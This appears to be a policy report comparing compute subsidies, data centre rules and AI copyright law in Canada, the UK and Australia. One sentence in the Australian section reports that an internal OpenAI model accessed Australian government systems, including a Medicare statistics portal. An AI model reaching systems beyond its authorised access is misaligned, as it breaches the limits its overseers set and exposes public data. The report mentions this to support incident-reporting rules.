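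A successful company signs an agreement, pays its cloud bills and claims the refund afterwards, so it needs enough cash to cover the whole bill until the refund arrives. Companies can claim the cost of training, fine-tuning and running models, but not taxes, support plans or data transfer fees. ISED reserves outright grants for projects with strong benefits to Canada and may offer a repayable contribution to projects with weaker benefits. Under a third arrangement, it waives repayment if the firm meets milestones such as registering intellectual property in Canada.

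In the first round, the refund depended on where the computers were. ISED paid two-thirds of the cost of compute in Canada and half the cost of compute abroad. The higher rate applied even if the provider was the Canadian subsidiary of an American company. On 26 November 2026 Solomon announced new rates that depend on who owns the provider. The fund will now pay up to 80 per cent of the bill if the provider is Canadian-owned and controlled, and up to 50 per cent if it is foreign-owned. The first call under these rules is for health and life sciences companies, which have until 4 January 2027 to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the programme runs until March 2030.

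Suppose a company that builds software for reading medical scans has a cloud bill of C$1 million, all of it eligible, and receives a grant at the full rate.

| Provider | Refund rate | Government pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, new rules | 80% | C$800,000 | C$200,000 |
| Foreign-owned but in Canada, new rules | 50% | C$500,000 | C$500,000 |
| Either of these, old rules | 67% | C$670,000 | C$330,000 |

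The gap between the new rates gives Canadian providers a lot of room to charge more. The company pays the same with either provider when

0.2 × Canadian price = 0.5 × foreign price

so a Canadian provider could charge up to 2.5 times as much before the company saved money by going elsewhere. At that price the government would be paying C$2 million for work that it could have supported for C$500,000. Competition between Canadian providers should keep prices well below this, and applicants have to show ISED their quotes or invoices. But even a 30 per cent mark-up would leave the company paying only C$260,000, while the government's share rose to C$1.04 million. The company has little reason to bargain when someone else pays most of the bill.

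The sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. At an assumed price of C$4 per GPU hour, the largest permitted project would get 1.25 million GPU hours, about 0.4 per cent of the computing used for Grok 4. Even C$1 billion, the whole fund, spent at the 80 per cent rate on a single model, would support slightly less computing than Grok 4 used. The recipients so far are companies like SenseNet, which detects wildfires, and Spare, which plans public transport routes. They may well be worth supporting, but they aren't trying to build frontier models.

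### The ownership test

According to McIntyre's *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (2026), a provider qualifies for the higher rate only if it is incorporated, owned and operated in Canada, makes its decisions there, and stores and processes data there. The government had not previously spelled out what Canadian control meant.

A data centre in Ontario gives a Canadian hospital limited protection from US government orders if the operator has an American parent company. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad. The US government could also order an American provider to stop serving foreign customers, much as its export order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

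The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that wants less public money to go to foreign firms, welcomed the rule. Its managing director, Vass Bednar, called it "the clearest definition we've seen", and the institute wants similar criteria for federal contracts generally. But ISED spokesperson Leela Polushin told McIntyre that the definition applies only to this subsidy, though the principle that Canada must keep control of critical capabilities applies elsewhere too. Applying the definition to all federal contracts would be much harder, since the government relies on American cloud companies.

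The main practical problem is supply, because little compute is under Canadian control yet. HIVE Digital Technologies is building a national network of AI data centres through its subsidiary BUZZ HPC. It had 5,500 GPUs running when it announced a new site near Toronto, according to Blackridge Research's *HIVE Digital's BUZZ HPC Plans 320 MW AI Data Center Near Toronto*. Isambard-AI has about as many. Start-ups were already struggling to find chips before the new rates. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026).

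If Canadian providers have few chips to spare, a larger subsidy will mostly raise their prices, at least at first. Solomon argues that the higher rate creates the demand that will persuade investors to build Canadian-owned infrastructure. He may be right over several years, but a new data centre takes longer to pay for itself than the fund will last, and lenders will wonder what happens to demand once the refunds stop. Companies that choose a foreign provider also get a smaller refund than under the old rules, 50 per cent instead of 67. This seems hard on start-ups that need chips or software no Canadian provider offers.

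Canadian ownership of the provider also doesn't end the dependence on chips from Nvidia and other American designers. Chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre, so a good part of each refund passes through the Canadian provider to an American company. The consultancy BCG thinks Canada is unlikely to build its own chips and recommends working with trusted partners on the parts of the supply chain that Canada can't control. It still regards domestically controlled compute as the foundation of resilience. That is reasonable, because chips that a Canadian company has already installed will normally keep working if relations with Washington worsen, whereas an American cloud provider could suspend an account the same day. Upgrades and replacements would still be at risk. Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto, wants to supply an alternative, and McIntyre has reported that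 it is lobbying the government for data centre funding and sovereign AI contracts.

### Slow awards and likely deadweight

The first call closed on 31 July 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days, or by mid-December at the latest. Solomon announced the first awards in May 2026, C$66 million for 44 projects, according to the Government of Canada (2026). Another 45 companies got C$52 million in November. There had been no second call, so they had presumably waited almost 16 months. Start-ups often raise enough money to last 18 months or two years, so help this slow is of limited use to a company deciding where to base itself.

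Solomon said in May that the fund was oversubscribed (BetaKit, *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund*, 2026). Yet by late November the government had committed only C$118 million of the original C$300 million. Adding C$700 million doesn't fix this slow pace. To commit the rest of the enlarged fund by March 2030, ISED will have to commit about C$22 million a month, nearly four times its average since the fund opened in March 2025.

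The eligibility rules also make it likely that the refund will pay for compute that companies would have bought anyway. They favour companies that already have customers or investors and a cloud contract, which are the ones most able to pay for compute themselves. One of the November recipients, Solink, an Ottawa company that analyses security video, has raised more than US$100 million. The refund may let Solink run more experiments, but the company would surely have bought compute without it. Excluding well-funded firms would probably achieve more per dollar, though more projects would fail.

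The change in rates lets evaluators compare the two rounds. In the first, companies had no financial reason to prefer a Canadian-owned provider to an American one with data centres in Canada, and now they have a strong one. If ISED published prices and the share of spending that went to each kind of provider in both rounds, evaluators could fairly easily see whether the ownership test had shifted business or just raised costs.

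### The UK and Australia

On 17 July 2026 the UK government began a smaller experiment by adding a cloud access call to the AI Research Resource. If the call relies on the £250 million cloud contract, the government buys the computing time and users receive hours of it instead of a refund.

This would suit a new company better than the Canadian method because the company would not need cash up front, and a government buying for hundreds of users can bargain for a lower price. But a Canadian company chooses its own provider, and paying at least a fifth of the bill gives it some reason not to waste compute. The British government has ruled out replacing foreign cloud providers, so it has less reason to copy the Canadian ownership test.

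Australia's closest equivalent is probably a general tax break, the R&D Tax Incentive. At 2025 rates, a company with a turnover below A$20 million could get back 43.5 per cent of its eligible research spending, which can include cloud computing. The incentive helps with the cost of experiments but not of serving customers, and it gives no extra reward for using an Australian provider. Canada and the UK also offer tax relief for research, so it doesn't put Australian start-ups ahead.

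### Cohere's data centre

Canada's biggest award for commercial compute came before any of these ownership rules. In December 2024 the federal government promised Cohere, the Toronto model developer, up to C$240 million towards its use of a new multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada. That is about twice what the Compute Access Fund has committed to its 89 recipients combined. CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out Nvidia chips, runs the data centre.

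Under the November 2026 test, CoreWeave would count as foreign-owned, and a small company renting the same machines could claim only the 50 per cent rate. The award makes more sense as support for Cohere. It gives a Canadian-owned developer a place to train models in Canada, and it may have brought some training runs into the country, since Cohere had used Google's cloud for earlier models. Cohere also needed a large number of chips quickly, and probably no Canadian provider could have supplied them in 2024. But the award did not secure compute that no foreign government could interrupt, if that was its aim.

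### Guaranteeing 500 megawatts

Refunds help companies rent chips that are already installed. To get more installed, the government has spent two years looking for a way to support private data centres. In December 2024 Justin Trudeau's government offered C$15 billion in loans and equity, hoping to generate C$45 billion in projects with Canadian pension funds. The Logic reported that the programme never launched and that Mark Carney's first budget, in November 2025, did not revive it. In January 2026 the government invited proposals for data centres of more than 100 megawatts and offered to sign memoranda of understanding with developers. The law firm Torys pointed out in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that the announcement gave few details of how a memorandum would lead to support. By May the telecoms company TELUS was working with the government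 on one of these projects (Government of Canada, 2026).

Budget 2026, which the government presented on 5 November, promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, using "backstops and offtake agreements" to attract private money. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the C$2 billion compute strategy, explained to BetaKit how this might work. He said a developer needs large commitments from customers before a bank will finance a data centre. Demand is so high that the developer can choose its customers, and it will prefer a big foreign company with a strong credit rating to a start-up that may not exist in three years. Mullin said the government could bring a group of start-ups together and guarantee their purchases.

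The government has not settled the terms, which matter because a backstop and an offtake agreement expose taxpayers to different losses. Suppose a group of start-ups promises to buy C$100 million of compute a year, and those responsible for C$40 million of it go out of business. With a backstop, the government would cover the missing C$40 million, less whatever the operator earned by reselling that capacity. If demand was strong, the operator could resell all of it and the government would pay nothing. If prices had halved, resale would bring in C$20 million and the government would pay the other C$20 million.

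In an offtake agreement, the government would promise to buy the compute itself. It would owe the full C$100 million every year and recover what it could from start-ups or other users. In both cases, taxpayers would bear the loss if demand failed, but the developer and its lenders would keep most of the profit if demand held up, unless the government negotiated a share.

Guarantees appeal to finance ministers because they cost little when they are announced. The risk is that a slump in AI would bankrupt start-ups and lower the price of compute at the same time, so the government would have to cover the most contracts when the spare capacity was worth least.

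The 500 megawatts would more than double Canada's AI data centre capacity, which BCG estimates at 300 megawatts today, according to BetaKit. HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, expects sites totalling 390 megawatts to support about 130,000 GPUs, or 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 500 megawatts would support around 167,000 GPUs, thirty times as many as Isambard-AI has. Running together for 90 days, they could do all of Grok 4's training even if they were no faster than Isambard-AI's chips, and new ones would be several times faster. This is the only one of Canada's compute policies on the scale of frontier training. But the capacity may be spread over several sites and many companies, which would leave no single developer with enough for a frontier model.

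Canada may also get much of this capacity without a guarantee. Bell, another telecoms company, already plans a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. Mullin calls 500 megawatts a reasonable target, and thinks it is a lot now but may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. If demand grows that fast, developers will build anyway, and the guarantee will mainly affect who gets to use the chips. That could still help a Canadian start-up that would otherwise lose its place to a foreign company, and the guarantee would cost taxpayers very little. If demand were weak, the guarantee would add the most hardware, but it would also cost the most, and Canada would have the least use for another 500 megawatts.

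## Attracting private data centres with land, power and planning rules

Companies will pay for data centres themselves if they can get land, a grid connection and permission to build, and governments can help with all three at little cost to their budgets. The UK and Canada are mainly trying to make building easier. Australia already had plenty of interested developers, so its government is asking them for something in return.

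A private data centre mainly brings the country hardware. If the operator uses the chips for inference, local technicians maintain them, but the researchers and training runs stay elsewhere. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference, but frontier training needs them all on one very fast network, while inference can be spread over smaller sites near users. Even a centre built for training may bring few researchers, since they can work remotely.

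### What a developer needs

The grid connection is usually the slowest part of a data centre project. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, about as much as 300,000 British homes, and the network company may have to build new lines and substations to supply it. Developers also apply for more sites than they intend to build, which lengthens the connection queue. Governments can reorder the queue and decide who pays for the lines, but can do little to speed up the construction of substations.

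Planning rules are easier to change because governments set them by law. The UK government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and has since let developers of large ones seek consent from ministers instead of the local council. Data centres use water mostly for cooling, and developers can reduce that use by buying different equipment. The UK, Canadian and Australian governments have almost no control over the supply of chips. Nvidia decides which customers to supply first, factories in Taiwan limit how many chips are made, and the US government can restrict exports.

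Britain does worst on electricity prices. In 2023 its industrial users paid an average of about 26p per kilowatt-hour, the highest price in the International Energy Agency's comparison and about four times the American price of 6.5p. At those prices, electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre would cost £228 million a year in Britain and £57 million in the United States. The site would hold about 33,000 chips at HIVE's figure of 3 kilowatts per chip. If each chip cost an assumed £30,000 and lasted five years, the chips would cost £200 million a year, less than the British electricity bill.

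Very large users pay less than the average price for electricity, so the gap they face is probably smaller. The gap matters most for training, because developers can train models wherever power is cheap. Inference for British hospitals or banks may have to stay in Britain whatever the price.

### The UK's AI Growth Zones

An AI Growth Zone is a place where the government promises to help developers get power and planning consent. In 2025 DSIT invited councils, landowners and developers to propose sites, and it looked for ones that could get at least 500 megawatts by 2030. A developer in a designated zone still needs planning permission and a grid connection.

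DSIT set up a Delivery Unit to help the zones secure power, planning approval and customers. Each zone also gets £5 million to encourage local use of AI. From April 2027, zones in Scotland are due to get a discount on electricity of up to £24 per megawatt-hour, and those in North East England up to £14. Scotland often has more wind power than the transmission lines can carry south, so the system operator pays wind farms to switch off. A data centre north of the bottleneck can use some of the surplus, but on calm days it adds to demand.

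For the 100-megawatt centre above, the Scottish discount would save at most £21 million a year, about an eighth of the gap with American prices. That might persuade a developer to choose Lanarkshire over London, but probably not over Texas.

The five zones are at very different stages:

- Culham in Oxfordshire, the first, is on a fusion research site owned by the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The government planned to start with 100 megawatts and grow to 500.
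- North East England includes Blyth, where the American investor Blackstone plans a £10 billion campus, and Cobalt Park near Newcastle.
- North Wales covers sites on Anglesey and in Gwynedd. DSIT counts the small nuclear reactors planned there as nearby renewable power, but nuclear power isn't renewable and the reactors are unlikely to run before the mid-2030s.
- South Wales follows the M4 motorway and includes a former Ford engine plant at Bridgend.
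- Lanarkshire in Scotland, designated in January 2026, is a project of the Scottish operator DataVita with CoreWeave as a partner. It is to have its own small grid.

The zones' gross investment figure of £28.2 billion is weak evidence of how much investment the zones caused, as Blyth shows. Blackstone announced its £10 billion investment there in September 2024 and the council approved the campus in March 2025, months before the government created the North East zone. If DSIT's total includes Blyth, more than a third of it was already planned. The zone may still get the campus connected to the grid sooner, and evaluators could measure that by comparing connection dates inside the zones with those of similar projects outside.

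### Stargate UK

Stargate UK, the best-known project in the zones, is also the one in most doubt. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale announced it in September 2025, naming it after OpenAI's much larger building programme in the United States. OpenAI planned to take up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly expand to 31,000 later, at sites including Cobalt Park. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, blaming energy costs and regulation, but did not rule out resuming it.

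OpenAI has an interest in blaming things that ministers could change, so its explanation isn't strong evidence about what went wrong. But its complaint about energy is plausible given the prices above, and the discount for the North East would have covered only a small part of the price difference.

The pause to Stargate UK set back frontier development in Britain less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI wanted the chips mainly to run its models for British customers who need their data processed in the country, such as public services and financial firms. The first 8,000 chips would have been about one and a half times as many as Isambard-AI has, and 31,000 would need roughly 93 megawatts at 3 kilowatts each. The project would have given Britain useful hardware, and perhaps given those customers more secure access, but OpenAI would have kept training its main models in America.

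Another September 2025 announcement was for an Nscale site at Loughton in Essex, with about 23,000 chips and Microsoft as the customer. The site is outside the Growth Zones, which suggests that a developer with a committed customer and a suitable site does not need Growth Zone status.

### Australia's expectations become rules

Australia began with expectations that are not legally binding. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published on 23 March, asks operators to serve the national interest, pay for new clean power and their share of the grid, save water, train Australian workers and support local research. Energy-intensive proposals that fall well short face delay because federal regulators will not prioritise them, but this has limited force where the main approvals come from the states.

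Only the last of these requests goes much beyond hardware and jobs. The government expects large compute providers to offer computing time on favourable terms to Australian start-ups, researchers and charities, and to base engineers and researchers in the country as part of any major investment. It sets no numbers, so a company could probably comply by opening a small office in Sydney and offering some free computing credits.

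In July Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised to turn much of this into law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* says large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and cut consumption when the grid needs it. *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Albanese wanted them "to be net-generators, not net-users", which means putting at least as much energy into the grid as they take out.

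An Australian solar farm produces about a quarter of its maximum output over a year, so the operator of a 100-megawatt centre running constantly would have to underwrite roughly

100 megawatts ÷ 0.25 = 400 megawatts of solar panels

At an assumed A$1.5 million per megawatt, the solar farm would cost A$600 million. That is probably less than a third of the cost of the chips, and the farm would earn money from its electricity. The data centre operator need not own the farm, because a long contract to buy its power would usually be enough for a bank to finance it. Matching supply to demand is harder, because the panels produce nothing at night and the data centre runs continuously. Someone also has to pay for batteries, hydro or gas plants to fill the gaps, which the industry calls firming.

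Stanciuc calls the obligation heavier than anything the big cloud companies face in Europe or the United States. That is probably an overstatement, because Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must bring generation or storage to match their demand and meet most of their annual consumption from additional renewables. But Ireland acted under pressure, after it had effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin, while Australia is choosing such a policy early.

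### The argument over renewables

The federal government at first wanted the new power to be renewable and in the same state as the data centre. At a meeting of energy ministers on 28 July, six of the eight states and territories agreed to the plan, while Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed it, according to PV Tech's *Queensland and the Northern Territory break ranks*. Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, responded that states could exceed the national minimum but not weaken it, as PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape* (2026) reported.

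A month later the prime minister partly gave way. Queensland and the Northern Territory, which own power stations, had asked for rules that did not favour any energy source. Mansour, Webb and colleagues report in *Nine governments, one rulebook* (2026) that the federal government agreed, and they doubt it could have overridden the states anyway. Information Age also described the outcome as a concession in its headline, *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026).

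The proposals that followed in September left the position less clear. *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that operators would underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset all their demand but could use natural gas to keep supply steady. Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported doubts about whether the proposals would tie data centres to wind and solar. Flexibility over gas makes a site easier for a developer to power, but it also makes it harder for the government to keep its promise that AI will help the energy transition.

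### Separate conditions for training

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) gave the public three weeks to respond, from 18 September to 9 October (PM&C, *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, 2026). The proposed duties depend on size. Centres below 30 megawatts would be exempt, and those between 30 and 100 megawatts would face basic energy and water rules (Mills, *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, 2026). The government would add duties on community engagement and workforce training for centres above 100 megawatts and for companies with 150 megawatts across several sites.

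The consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), also sets out separate conditions for companies that train AI models in Australia. They cover security and safety, investment in local research and skills, and support for writers, artists and journalists. The companies would have to report certain AI incidents to the authorities.

Mills connects the proposals with Albanese's disclosure in September that an internal OpenAI model had accessed Australian government systems in June, including a portal for Medicare statistics. Prompt reporting would have helped, but a duty that applies only to companies training models in Australia might not have covered OpenAI, which trains its models elsewhere.

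PM&C describes investment in training as a "step-change in benefits", yet it proposes more conditions for training than for inference. A foreign developer can avoid the extra conditions by training its models abroad, for example in Texas, and serving Australian customers from Australian data centres. The conditions could still be worth having if developers badly want to train in Australia, but copyright law already discourages them from doing so.

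Australian politicians and researchers disagree about the value of hosting a training run. James Paterson, an opposition frontbencher, has warned that slow regulation could deprive the country of national security benefits. The AI researcher Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales sees "absolutely no benefit" to national security in a foreign company training its models there. Walsh is closer to the truth if the company can move the finished weights out of Australia and has no obligations to the government. Enforceable rules on security and incidents would give Australia some access and influence, but not control of the model.

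The federal government intends to legislate in early 2027, so these duties are not yet binding. It promises faster, simpler approvals, but Mansour and colleagues expect developers to have to comply with the federal law and still obtain the usual state consents. The new law will add a step unless the states drop some of their own requirements.

New South Wales went ahead and introduced its own bill in August. The law firm Corrs describes proposals for a refundable-style entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt, to deter speculative applications, and a network upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt around Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong. For a 100-megawatt centre in those areas, the bond would be A$3 million and the fee A$20 million. A serious developer can afford both, but they may deter someone who applies for ten sites in the hope of selling one.

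### NextDC in Sydney and Anthropic in the Western Downs

Two frontier developers have made deals for data centre capacity in Australia while these rules are being developed. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NextDC, an Australian data centre company, for a A$7 billion campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney. Such memorandums usually don't commit either side to spend anything. OpenAI would be the main customer of the site, which NextDC calls S7 and has planned for about 550 megawatts. NextDC still needed planning approval when the two companies signed.

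The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) reports that Anthropic has gone further by signing its first long-term lease in Australia. The Singapore-based developer Zerra DC is building the data centre in Queensland's Western Downs, more than 200 kilometres west of Brisbane. The project will cost about A$30 billion, which makes it the largest in the country. The article does not give the centre's capacity or mention planning approval, so the cost is a poor guide to how much computing Australia will have or when.

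Anthropic will use the centre to run Claude, not to train it. The lease followed the company's memorandum with the Australian government, but Anthropic's need for capacity near customers in the region may have mattered as much. The site is in Queensland, one of the two jurisdictions that resisted the renewables rule. If the final law is as flexible as the state wants, the project could be easier to power.

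Neither deal has so far brought training to Australia. In September an OpenAI executive warned that the company could not invest in training centres there under current copyright law. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes AI firms using the prospect of billions in data centre spending to seek a copyright exception. Some of that spending is less conditional than it sounds, because companies need local capacity anyway to serve Australian users quickly or keep their data in the country.

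### Canada's large centres and provincial power

Canada's federal government is looking for partners to build a few very large sites. The 2026 strategy calls for data centres that can grow to at least 100 megawatts each and aims for 850 megawatts by 2030, according to Global News' *Canada unveils AI strategy with plans for widespread adoption, data centres*. In June the government was still "finalizing" the partnerships. It later promised in Budget 2026 to back 500 megawatts, but this may be part of the same capacity, so adding the two figures could double-count some of it.

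Even the larger target is only about 15 per cent of the strategy's 5.5-gigawatt forecast of what commercial users will need by 2030. At 3 kilowatts per chip, it would power about 283,000 chips. As with the 500 megawatts, these may be spread over too many sites and customers for a frontier training run.

Ottawa can offer money, land and a quick federal review, but the provinces control most of the electricity. Hydro-Québec needs the Quebec government's approval before it connects new customers of 5 megawatts or more. British Columbia has decided to ration power through a competition that offers 300 megawatts to AI and 100 to other data centres every two years. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator temporarily limited large new users to a total of 1,200 megawatts, after receiving requests for more than ten times as much. The province now encourages developers to supply their own power.

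These limits make the federal target harder to reach than would be expected from Canada's reputation for cheap hydropower. British Columbia's entire two-year allocation for AI would cover little more than a third of the 850 megawatts, and the province does not have to give it to the federal government's preferred partners. Alberta has fewer limits for a developer that builds a gas plant, which would suit a company that wants to build quickly but not one that came to Canada for clean power.

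### How much is built

Developers and ministers usually announce a project's full planned size, which it may take years to reach and which depends on customers who have not signed contracts. The table lists each stage of the main projects separately. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Project | Announced | Approved | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham Growth Zone, UK | 100 MW, later 500 MW | Zone designated; capacity – | – | – |
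| Blackstone campus, Blyth, UK | £10 billion | Council consent in 2025; capacity – | – | – |
| Stargate UK | 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 (about 24 to 93 MW) | – | Paused in April 2026 | – |
| NextDC S7, Sydney | About 550 MW, A$7 billion | Approval still needed in December 2025 | – | – |
| Zerra DC, Western Downs, Queensland | About A$30 billion | – | Building reported; capacity – | – |
| Canadian large-scale programme | 850 MW by 2030 | Partnerships unfinished in June 2026 | – | – |

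The last column, which would show whether policy had brought in hardware, is empty, partly because these projects are so recent. A large data centre takes two or three years to build once it has power, so it would be fairer to judge the Growth Zones in 2028.

### Jobs, tax and electricity bills

DSIT's figures for the five zones are £28.2 billion of investment and 15,000 jobs, or almost £1.9 million per job. Many of those jobs will be in construction and will end once the centres are built. A finished 100-megawatt centre might employ one or two hundred people, so a town that gives up a large industrial site for one could easily have had more permanent jobs from a factory.

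The tax case for attracting data centres is stronger for local government than for the Treasury. Councils can collect business rates on a very valuable building, but British companies can often deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, which may wipe out their corporation tax while the chips are new.

However, data centres may raise electricity bills for other customers. An Australian industry coalition cited a forecast that data centre demand will grow from 3 to 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2035, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres*. Thirty terawatt-hours a year is an average load of 3.4 gigawatts. The coalition warned of a public backlash if operators drew on existing renewable power instead of paying for more. In the CCCLM's *Data Centres Communique*, the lord mayors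 of Australia's capital cities warn that data centres will compete with housing and industry for limited local grid capacity.

A less familiar risk is that data centres can destabilise the grid by disconnecting at the same time. In July 2024 a single fault in Virginia led 60 of them to do so, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. The AEMC, which sets the rules for Australia's electricity market, has proposed technical standards to prevent this in Australia.

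Residents also object to water use, noise, diesel generators and the loss of land. In Britain, ministers overruled a council to approve a data centre near Iver, west of London. Campaigners challenged the approval in court, and in January 2026 ministers conceded that it was flawed. Overriding local objections can therefore lose a developer more time than it saves, especially if officials don't assess the environmental effects thoroughly.

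Australia insists that data centre operators pay for new power and grid upgrades, which may deter a few of them but gives residents fewer reasons to oppose the others. Britain's electricity discount is politically riskier because households that already pay high prices may ask why an American company gets cheaper power. New South Wales also wants data centres to guarantee payment for the grid capacity they reserve, even if they never use it. Without such a rule, a slump in AI could leave other customers paying for lines and substations built for data centres that never opened.

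## Copyright law and permission to train models

To train a model, a developer copies a huge number of books, articles, songs and images, most of which belong to other people. If one country's law treats that copying as infringement, the developer can do it in another country and still sell the model in the first. Copyright law can therefore determine where developers train models, even though it rarely stops them from selling those models.

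Relaxing copyright law to allow AI training requires almost no government spending. Writers, musicians and publishers bear most of the cost, and they have strongly opposed the idea in Britain and Australia.

### Copying at home and copying abroad

A developer copies works when it downloads them to build a dataset, stores and cleans them, and loads them into the chips' memory in batches during training. Copyright gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so each copy needs either permission or an exception. Copyright law is territorial, so each copy is governed by the law of the country where it is made.

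Training a model in Australia would involve copying the developer's whole dataset there, and only a small part of it would be Australian. International treaties require Australia to protect foreign works much as it protects its own. If parliament permitted training only on Australian works, American novelists and British newspapers could still sue over copies made in Australia. The Australian debate is mostly about Australian artists, so people often miss this point.

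The leading British case is Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for using millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its pictures, and British law forbids importing such copies.

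In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy imported into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but she found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over versions of its watermark that appeared in some generated images. The question about imported models was difficult enough that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on it.

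Although Stability AI had its head office in London, it avoided British liability for training, so this liability depends much more on where a company's computers are than on where the company is based. A stricter British rule on training would not have helped Getty in its lawsuit against Stability AI, because the rule would not have applied to training done abroad.

A week later, a court in Munich took a different view in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the memorised lyrics counted as copies. If other courts agreed, a developer could infringe copyright just by hosting its model in a country, so training abroad would protect it less.

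The European Union's AI Act requires developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model. Such a rule removes much of the reason to train elsewhere, though a developer might respond by keeping its model out of the market.

### Fair use and the countries with exceptions

American law has no specific exception for training, so developers rely on the general defence of fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use and whether it transforms the work, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

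In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled for US$1.5 billion, or roughly US$3,000 for each of 500,000 books, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). Another judge in the same court ruled for Meta that month, but suggested that training would often be unlawful if copyright owners could prove that it damaged the market for their work. These rulings help American developers but do not give them a settled right to train on copyrighted work. Australia's Treasury counted about 81 AI copyright lawsuits in US courts by February 2026.

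Japan and Singapore have statutory text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Since 2019, Japan has allowed anyone to copy a work for data analysis, including commercial analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner. Singapore's 2021 law permits copying for "computational data analysis" if the user has lawful access to the work, and contracts cannot override this permission.

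| | What the law allows | Can owners opt out? | Commercial training without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, decided case by case | No formal system | Some favourable rulings, not settled |
| Japan | Data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No general right | Usually allowed |
| Singapore | Data analysis with lawful access | No | Allowed |
| European Union | Data mining with lawful access | Yes, in machine-readable form | Allowed unless the owner opts out |
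| UK | Data analysis for non-commercial research | Not by contract | No specific exception |
| Canada | Fair dealing for listed purposes, including research | No formal system | Unclear |
| Australia | Fair dealing for a short list of purposes | No formal system | Very unlikely to be lawful |

### The UK drops its preferred option

British ministers have tried twice to relax the law. In 2022 they proposed extending the copyright exception for non-commercial research to any purpose, but they dropped the plan the next year after the creative industries objected. In December 2024 the Labour government opened a consultation with four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, create a broad exception, or create an exception that lets rights holders opt out. It preferred the last, along with a requirement that developers be more open about the material they had used. The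 AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month later, recommended rules at least as competitive as the EU's.

More than 11,500 people and organisations replied to the government's consultation. Among those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in every case and 3 per cent chose the government's option. Respondents were self-selected and creators' groups had campaigned for replies, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they did show ministers that few people would defend the plan.

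Parliament fought over the issue during debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, proposed making developers disclose the copyright works they had used. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this proposal, and the Commons removed each one until the Lords gave way in June 2025. The final Act required the government only to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

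When the government published that report in March 2026, it no longer supported the opt-out exception and had no preferred alternative. It wanted more evidence before changing the law, so the existing law stayed in place.

That law hurts small British developers more than Google DeepMind, whose researchers can work in London and run experiments on computers abroad. A start-up that the government has given free hours on Isambard-AI has to do its copying in Bristol. If it trains a commercial model there on text from the web, it takes a legal risk, because the government has not made clear what it may train on. It could reduce that risk by renting chips in Singapore.

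### Canada leaves it to the courts

Canadian law allows fair dealing for a fixed list of purposes, including research and private study. The Supreme Court has read the list generously since 2004 and has accepted that research can be commercial. A developer could argue that training is research, but a judge might rule that building a product to sell is not. The federal government consulted on AI and copyright in 2021 and 2023, and in 2025 it published a summary of the replies without proposing a change.

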